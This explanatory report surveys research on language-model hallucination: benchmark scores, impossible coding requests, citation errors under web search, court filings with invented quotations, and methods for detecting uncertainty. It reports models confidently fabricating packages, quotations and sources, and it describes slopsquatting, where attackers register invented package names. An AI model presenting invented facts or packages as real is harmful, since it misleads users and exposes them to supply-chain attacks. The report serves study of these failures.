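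The best accuracy on the same test then rose quickly, reaching 57% in a spring 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis and 67% by September. The best net score in September was 44, which GPT-6 Astra achieved mainly by guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model's hallucination rate as 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by four points, so the model was not simply declining questions it could have answered. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the Google model's higher place in the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations.

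In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It dropped the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The company publishes a sample of the new questions and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them. At launch, 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. If a future model does much better on the public questions, it was probably trained on them.

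| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | about 22% | 63.6% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | about 24% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

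The approximate figures follow from the published ones, since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

Fable 5.2 leads the new version on accuracy and net score, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Neither has a net score above the third-placed entry's 64, so neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly. But they gave false answers to at most about four questions in 100, a third as many as Fable 5.2.

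Which is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the nine-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues pair with a 90% confidence threshold, Fable 5.2's answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than declining every question. Either Gemini model would do better than that if it got even one question in ten right. Fable 5.2 might decline more often if it were told about the larger penalty, so this comparison applies only to the answers it gave under the test's milder warning.

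### Requests for things that do not exist

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, September 2026) tested models on 270 programming requests, across six programming languages, that nobody could fulfil. Some were for things that a theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly while using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package or language feature that does not exist. The right response was to point out the problem and perhaps suggest a real alternative.

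The researchers also wrote 91 control requests to detect models that refused everything. Most of these differed from an impossible request only in a small detail, such as a real package name in place of an invented one. They gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, and a judge model classified the 6,137 responses.

The models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. Most of the other responses were also acceptable, such as code that silently corrected a misspelt package name. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst. Only one of 1,547 responses to the controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models could have been much more cautious.

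Confident fabrications, meaning complete code with no warning, made up 66% of the hallucinations and a little over a third of all responses to the impossible requests. In some of the other hallucinations, the model warned that a package might not exist but wrote code for it anyway, or solved a different problem without saying so. Some of these would not count as hallucinations if the definition required the model to present a falsehood as fact, so the 66% is more useful for comparison with factual tests.

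In one request, a user in a hurry wanted to load settings with "dotenv-vault-lite", a JavaScript package that has never existed. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This is dangerous because an attacker can register a package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it, which is called slopsquatting.

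Requests that looked ordinary were more likely to mislead the models. The models caught 86% of misspelt package names but wrote code for 94% of plausibly spelt invented names. Presenting a task as routine work instead of asking a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. The overall rate of 54% therefore depends heavily on which requests the researchers wrote. The study also did not include the leading closed models.

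### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

Among the open-weight models in the original AA-Omniscience tests, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Some small models, such as the nine-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than others of similar or larger size because they guessed less often.

The programming study shows a similar split between two kinds of knowledge. On requests that were impossible in theory, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for models with up to seven billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and features it fell only from 88% to 61%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on all 22 requests for invented JavaScript and Rust packages. Textbooks explain why certain algorithms can't exist, and a larger model can learn the explanation and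 apply it to new cases. Package names are arbitrary, like birthdays, and training text almost never mentions that a particular name is unused. Checking a name against the official registry would show whether the package exists, and Dasu and colleagues recommend doing so whatever the size of the model.

The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning model o3 drew attention because o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. On PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, which led to both more correct claims and more false ones. These percentages appear to be shares of all questions. As a share of only the questions each model failed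 to answer correctly, which is how AA-Omniscience measures it, the hallucination rate would be about 80% for o3 and 30% for o1.

That comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 also reasoned before answering and the two models differed in other ways. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, so the effect can be tested on a single model. At its three highest settings, Fable 5.2 got 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions right and 12% or 13% wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at one setting in September and 43 at the next one up. More reasoning therefore changes little at the top of the range. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, though it may help the model work out an answer or notice a contradiction.

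Reasoning can also go on too long. In the programming study, MiniMax-M3 used up its output allowance on 28 of the 361 requests without producing an answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it still failed to answer five of them. MiniMax-M3 nevertheless had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models.

### Which errors the tests capture

In October 2026 Kim and colleagues argued that most hallucination research combines different failures into one number. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. About 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of these did not test whether rewording the question would have produced the right answer.

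Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, using two small models. The methods for reducing them worked far better on errors that some rewording could correct than on errors that survived every rewording. The detection methods gave higher warning scores to responses in which the model had already expressed doubt than to confident errors, so they were best at flagging responses that a reader would have checked anyway.

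AA-Omniscience meets part of this criticism, since it counts an admission of ignorance separately from a wrong answer. But each question is asked only once, in one wording, so Fable 5.2 may have got some questions wrong that it would answer correctly if they were worded differently. The company ran the original test ten times on a sample of models, and their overall scores barely changed, but a model could still have made different mistakes each time. The instruction to give only the answer also leaves models little room to add "probably". The test measures whether a model commits to an answer, which is only part of what users experience as false confidence.

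The graders make mistakes too. Dasu and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with human labels on 138 responses and found that they agreed on 130, or 94%. The judge marked five correct responses as hallucinations and three hallucinations as refusals. These errors partly cancel out, so an overall hallucination rate can be nearly right even when individual verdicts are wrong. The judge also tended to mark empty responses as refusals, so the researchers added a rule to prevent this.

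Artificial Analysis chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as its first grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives. Version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. The original grading instructions were inconsistent in places. They required a number to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, but gave an example in which 1.75 metres counts as correct for a man whose listed height is 1.73. Another example marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0, but also describes the answer as correct but incomplete.

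A few grading errors mattered little when leading models got half the questions wrong. If a model now appears to get 12 questions in 100 wrong, but the grader has misjudged two correct answers, a sixth of the model's apparent errors are the grader's mistakes.

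## Does giving models sources stop fabricated claims and citations?

Giving models sources prevents many fabrications but not all. On simple questions, search nearly solves the problem. GPT-5 got only about half of SimpleQA's questions right from memory, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. Models do worse when a fact has changed recently, when web pages disagree, or when an answer makes many detailed claims and cites a source for each. With search, the sources that models cite usually exist, but they often don't support the claims attached to them.

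### From the query to the citation

A model with a search tool typically goes through five steps to answer a question, and a different error can enter at each one.

1. The model writes a search query. If the query contains the wrong year or an outdated name, the search may miss the relevant pages.
2. The search engine returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). The page with the answer may be missing, or an outdated page may rank above it.
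3. The model decides which pages to open. It may open none and rely on the snippets, which can be out of date or leave out an important detail.
4. The model makes a claim. It may misread a page, trust the wrong one when two conflict, or repeat what it learned in training despite what the page says.
5. The model attaches a citation. The source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may even contradict it.

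A single answer can go wrong at several of these steps. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. They told Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and the words "CEO" and "leadership". It received 18 results, opened none, and replied that the statement was accurate, citing an old article on the company's site. Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

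The query was probably part of the problem, since a search for Chriss's name on PayPal's own site will tend to find pages from when he ran the company. Opening the article would have helped only if Luna had noticed its date and searched again.

### Answers from pages that the model never opened

To measure how common such errors are, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for or what a drug label says. Each fact has an old value and a current one, so an outdated answer is easy to recognise. They first tested Luna with its own web search. Then, for each question, they gave Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models the same ten search results, which always included the page with the right answer.

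Luna answered without opening a page 54% of the time with its own search and 10% of the time with the fixed results, so how often a model opens pages depends partly on the search tool. Among the open-weight models, the share of answers given without opening a page ranged from 3% for gpt-oss-120b to 76% for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the error rates with the fixed results for all the models combined.

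| | Opened no page | Opened a page but did not cite it | Opened a page and cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was outdated | 6.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Cited page contradicted the answer | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The gap was widest in sport, where the open-weight models gave outdated answers 20% of the time when they relied on snippets, compared with 2% when they opened a page and cited it. These facts were easy to find, because a player's current club is usually in the first line of his Wikipedia page.

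The table doesn't prove that opening a page prevents errors, because models may open pages for some kinds of question more than others. A more direct test used 50 false claims about sport. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page in the search results, it endorsed 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the right page in the prompt, it endorsed none. For gpt-oss-20b, the errors fell from 11 in 47 to one in 50.

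Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to eight. To see why a model might ignore a page in its own prompt, the researchers gave three models a prompt that stated a footballer's old club as fact and then supplied a page naming the new one. They measured how strongly each model favoured the two clubs at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club led for part of the later layers, but the old club overtook it just before the model answered. The page therefore influenced the computation without changing the answer. The researchers did not intervene in the layers to test what caused the reversal.

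Search still raised every model's accuracy at judging whether a claim was true, by 27 to 42 percentage points. The models gave the current answer to 86% to 95% of the plain questions they answered. Luna may do worse in ordinary conversation, however, because most prompts required it to finish with a fixed verdict, such as "accurate" or "cannot verify". In a separate check, this requirement reduced its endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points.

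### When the pages disagree

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer than 150 harder questions, taken from three existing tests. These questions often require a model to combine several pages about a changing subject. The questions in one of the tests had been revised until leading models failed, so the scores don't represent ordinary searches.

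Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%. Gemma 4 31B gained only two points, reaching 17%, although it had scored 92% on Walters and colleagues' plain questions, where one page contained the whole answer.

Hu and colleagues developed an automated method to find the step where each answer went wrong. It first checks whether the search returned all the necessary information. It then gives the model only the pages that contain the answer and asks the question again. If the model still fails, it has misinterpreted the evidence. If it succeeds, the method adds the other pages and asks once more. A failure then means those pages distracted the model. The results agreed closely with human verification.

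The most common problem for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate models, was that other pages misled them even though they had found the necessary information. Misinterpretation became more common as the questions got harder.

A page can mislead without being false, as in an example about who has won the most Album of the Year awards. One page, from before February 2024, correctly described two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied on four wins, but it is now out of date. Another, from 2026, names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists but not among all recipients. A model that simply relied on the newest page would get the answer wrong. Hu and colleagues found that relying on the newest page was enough to solve two earlier tests, because nearly all their misleading pages were older than the correct ones.

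The two studies locate the main problem at different steps, but both found that models usually answer correctly when given only the right page. Better search engines would therefore help, but a model would still have to open the relevant pages and work out which of them apply to the question.

Facts that change quickly can also make a test's answer key wrong. When Hu and colleagues checked the models' apparent failures, they found that some were errors in the answer key. In about three quarters of these, the correct answer had changed since the key was written.

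### Checking claims against the full source

HalluHard tests longer answers, such as research summaries, which may contain dozens of claims, each with its own citation. Of its 950 opening questions, 250 each are about law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 are about programming. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault had said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. Half the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from obscure papers with five to 30.

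After the model answers, a second model acts as the user and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

A judging system based on GPT-5-mini then picks out individual claims and looks for the cited sources, using up to five rounds of searches and reading full web pages and PDFs where needed. It checks whether the reference exists and has the right details, and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. The second check catches errors that the first would miss. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test includes time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

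Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks each response as a whole. It counts the response as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The hallucination rate in HalluHard is the share of responses that fail this check for programming, and the share of checked claims that fail for the other three subjects. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of those three subjects and checked five claims per answer.

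Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
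| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

In HalluHard, search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, although some accounts present the paper as evidence that search does not help. The rate rose in two of the eight comparisons, for Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on law. Those rises were only two or three points, on at most 600 programming responses and 1,500 legal claims, so they may be due to chance.

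Search prevented faulty references much better than it prevented unsupported claims. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 84% to 30% for Opus 4.5, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2.

One reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The judge could open them, so it could check details that the models had not read. Claude also cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from sensibly choosing sources it could read, which does not mean it understood research papers better.

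A claim that fails this test can still be true, because a model can cite the wrong source for a true statement. The judge is also imperfect. In a check of more than 120 claims, it agreed with two postgraduate students on 97% of the references but only 88% of the decisions about content. The students agreed with each other on about 93% of both.

HalluHard's rates are also much higher than those of Walters and colleagues, who found that cited pages contradicted between 1% and 9% of answers, depending on the model. HalluHard's rates also include claims that the cited page doesn't mention, and its questions require much more detailed answers.

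Errors became more common later in the conversation in every subject except programming. The models had access to their earlier answers, and between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question appeared again in a later answer. Errors became less common in programming conversations, probably because these tended to move from a broad request to a specific fix, which left less to invent.

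GPT-5.2 hallucinated less on the legal questions when it reasoned before answering, but more reasoning did not always lower the rate further. Without search, its hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44% and 47% at all three settings tested. When models reasoned more, they tended to write longer answers with more references, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

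Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. Some were about paintings and papers that did not exist, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the item was invented and gave false answers more often when it was real. An obscure paper may appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. However, models sometimes fail to recognise inventions, as Dasu and colleagues' made-up package names showed.

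### News and civic questions

HalluHard deliberately uses difficult material. Two other projects asked human reviewers to judge chatbots' answers to questions ordinary people might ask, and also found problems with outdated information and citations.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff rated the answers for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

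Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, so a reader in Scotland might act on a rule that applies only in England. A test that only looks for invented facts could miss this problem, because each statement may be true in some part of the country. Asking the questions every day also revealed inconsistencies that a single round would have missed.

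The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out a larger study of news answers with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. A summary from the German broadcaster DW, also titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, reports that journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the more than 3,000 answers they reviewed. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

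The 45% includes answers with missing citations, too little context or opinion presented as fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. Gemini also raised the average considerably, since 76% of its answers had significant problems, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because chatbots compete with them for audiences. In July 2026, the EBU was using the results to argue for stronger rules on AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the study was nine months old, and the companies had released several new models. The EBU's press release (2025) had already noted some improvement since an earlier BBC study that year. Even if each answer has become more reliable, more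 people now get news from chatbots. Their share rose from about 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to surveys by the Reuters Institute.

### Why invented citations keep appearing

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short papers on 42 topics and checked the references. They found that 55% of the works cited by the GPT-3.5 version did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. In 2026, as part of a retest of published findings, Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that the best of them rarely fabricated references.

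Yet invented citations still appear in court filings and research papers. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on false material generated by AI. It contained about 500 cases by the autumn of 2025 and has grown since. In January 2026, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in about 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

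One of the court cases is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which a California appeal court decided in September 2025. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it through. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000.

The retest and the court cases are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Queen and Zou measured how often a model invents a citation in response to a particular set of prompts. The database counts the times that someone used false material in court and a judge noticed. Greater use could produce more false citations even while models improve. Suppose, hypothetically, that people ask for 1,000 citations and 55% are invented, which makes 550 false citations. If they later ask for 100,000 and only 1% are invented, there are 1,000.

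Many people also don't use the best available models. In HalluHard, without search, the average hallucination rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 72% for the full GPT-5 and 59% for the newer GPT-5.2, all with little or no reasoning. A lawyer using an old or free model may see many more errors than a researcher testing the leading ones. The database can't show how much this matters, because many of its entries don't identify the AI tool.

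Even a strong model can have trouble supporting a specific claim. On HalluHard, Opus 4.5 gave faulty references for 39% of its claims about research when it could not search. Queen and Zou's test makes different demands, which helps explain why the results seem to conflict. A model writing a short paper on a broad topic can cite well-known works that it remembers. HalluHard's questions are about particular points, often from obscure papers, and a reference counts as faulty if its details are wrong, even when the work exists. Legal arguments can be more like HalluHard's questions, because a lawyer may need a case that supports one precise proposition, and there may not be one.

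Delay accounts for some of the recent cases. The *Noland* appeal began in 2023, so the 2025 ruling is weak evidence about 2025 models. But delay can't explain the errors in the NeurIPS papers, which were all submitted in 2025.

Better detection has probably increased the count too. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, and conference organisers can scan thousands of reference lists automatically. In *Noland*, the court declined to award the opposing lawyers their legal fees because they had not reported the false quotations, which gives lawyers a financial reason to check. Nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed in 2023, so the growth of the database does not prove that the number of errors has grown.

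Misquotation of real sources has the most direct experimental support as an explanation. Charlotin's database includes false quotations and misrepresented cases as well as nonexistent ones, so it can keep growing even if models stop inventing cases. Under controlled conditions, HalluHard found far more unsupported claims than faulty references, and the ratio rose when models could search. In *Noland*, most of the cases the lawyer cited were real. Looking up the case names would have exposed only the few that did not exist, and someone had to read the judgments to find the false quotations.

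## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A model can, to some extent, tell when it does not know. Its stated confidence, the variation in its answers and its internal activity all tend to differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. But these signals miss many errors, and a model often answers confidently even when some of them suggest that it is unsure.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

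A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested this on very hard problems. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then tried to prove or disprove them. The table covers the 87 that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its predictions.

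| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's predictions implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. The predictions were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 24% of those it rated at 75% or more and 7% of the rest. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher prediction about 71% of the time. This measure is called the AUROC, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance, while 1 is perfect.

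Ranking and calibration are separate abilities. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and claims 60% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. ChatGPT's confidence estimates, by contrast, were far too high but roughly in the right order. Some of the excess probably came from how it chose the problems, because anyone who picks the tasks that look easiest will tend to pick those whose difficulty they have underestimated.

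On ordinary questions the best models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875 on average.

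Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so part of their advantage comes from getting more answers right.

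A good result on one test may not carry over to another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a high figure was a better indication of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

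### Base models and assistants

Base models are usually better calibrated than the assistants built from them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probability a model gave each option as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 22 for the assistants, although the assistants answered about 5% more of the questions correctly. The gap grew from 6 points to 11 for the largest Llama model, but from 6 to 42 for the smallest Gemma.

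The researchers also showed the assistants a proposed answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The assistants expressed more confidence when the answer appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving an answer into the user's message before asking about it therefore improves calibration without retraining.

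*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. As in the OpenAI theorem, pretraining should tend to correct a base model that puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time. This correction is possible only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its possible answers are distributed. That is plausible for a trivia question but not for a mathematics problem that the model must work through.

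Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of training signal as pretraining, but preference training and reinforcement learning reward good answers instead of accurate probabilities, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them. To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Many assistants were overconfident. In one family of models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the version that also had direct preference optimisation.

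Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were also poorly calibrated, but they were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right even when it made up a modest share of the samples.

### Semantic entropy

As the birthday example showed, a confabulation can change each time someone repeats the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step method that uses this variation to detect confabulations.

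1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. The researchers used ten samples at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
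3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread.

If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose someone asks ten times when a bridge opened. Five answers give 1931, three give 1932 and two give 1934. Then

$$H = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers would give zero if they all named the same year and about 2.30 nats, the maximum, if they all named different years. A chatbot could withhold its answer whenever the entropy exceeds a chosen limit. This version only counts answers. The original also has a version that weights them by the probabilities the model gave them, but the two work about equally well.

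The grouping step prevents differences in wording from being counted as uncertainty. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. But grouping can also cause a correct answer to be flagged as a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers because the year doesn't imply the day.

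For longer texts, the researchers split a passage into separate claims. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers them from scratch. If the new answers disagree with each other or with the claim, the claim is suspect.

Semantic entropy does not detect systematic errors, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If all ten answers give the same wrong year, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they all gave the right one.

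### When the samples all agree

Homogenisation can make this problem worse. If post-training leads a model to repeat one answer, its samples will agree even when it has little basis for that answer. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group.

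| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | Not released | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, post-trained as Zephyr | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained as Tulu 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The Qwen assistant's figure rose to 40% on the full set of 790 questions. Semantic entropy is zero for all of those questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. Token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each successive token within one answer, scored 0.603 on the same questions, only a little better than chance, but it needs no extra samples.

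Token entropy can help even when a model repeats the same answer, because the model may still give parts of that answer a low probability, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out. Token entropy can also be low when repeated answers differ. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters chose option D with a token entropy of zero, yet answered D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. The two measurements presumably used different settings, since a model with zero entropy on every token should give the same answer each time.

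Liu's results show that post-training can reduce variety, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The main analysis grouped answers by the pairs of letters they shared, which measures wording more than meaning. When Liu checked whether the answers implied each other, as Farquhar and colleagues did, the answers formed a single group for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions. Raising the limit on each answer from 40 tokens to 200 also reduced the share of questions with a single group, from 32% to 8% on a set of 50 questions.

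The base model's variety was not necessarily useful either. Its ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, so its entropy was close to the maximum for nearly every question and gave little indication of which ones it was likely to get wrong.

The choice of test also matters. TruthfulQA's questions prompt models to repeat misconceptions, which are the systematic errors that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues also tested assistants, but got much better results with other questions. Liu's experiments covered only open-weight models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, and sampling still helps with larger ones. When Kalai and colleagues had models abstain if two answers disagreed, a minimal version of the same idea, errors fell in all four of the leading models they tried. Liu sensibly recommends measuring how often a particular model repeats itself before relying on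 its samples to reveal uncertainty.

### Signals inside the model

Kim and colleagues found that signals from a model's internal activity were more informative than its output for detecting errors that persisted through every rewording of the question. For errors that some rewording corrected, variation in the meaning of the answers was the best indicator.

Some of these signals concern whether the model recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns. Some patterns indicated that the model recognised the person or thing in a question and could recall facts about it, while others indicated that it did not. Artificially strengthening the patterns for unfamiliar things made the model refuse questions about things it knew. Strengthening the patterns for familiar things made it invent details about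 unfamiliar ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers found these patterns in a base model, but altering them also changed the refusals of the chat model built from it. Post-training therefore seems to have reused a distinction that the base model had already learned.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads the model to say it does not know is active by default, and recognising a familiar name suppresses it. The model can hallucinate if a name is familiar enough to suppress the circuit but the model has no relevant facts to recall. This would help explain why the models in the HalluHard study gave false answers more often about real but obscure papers and paintings than about invented ones.

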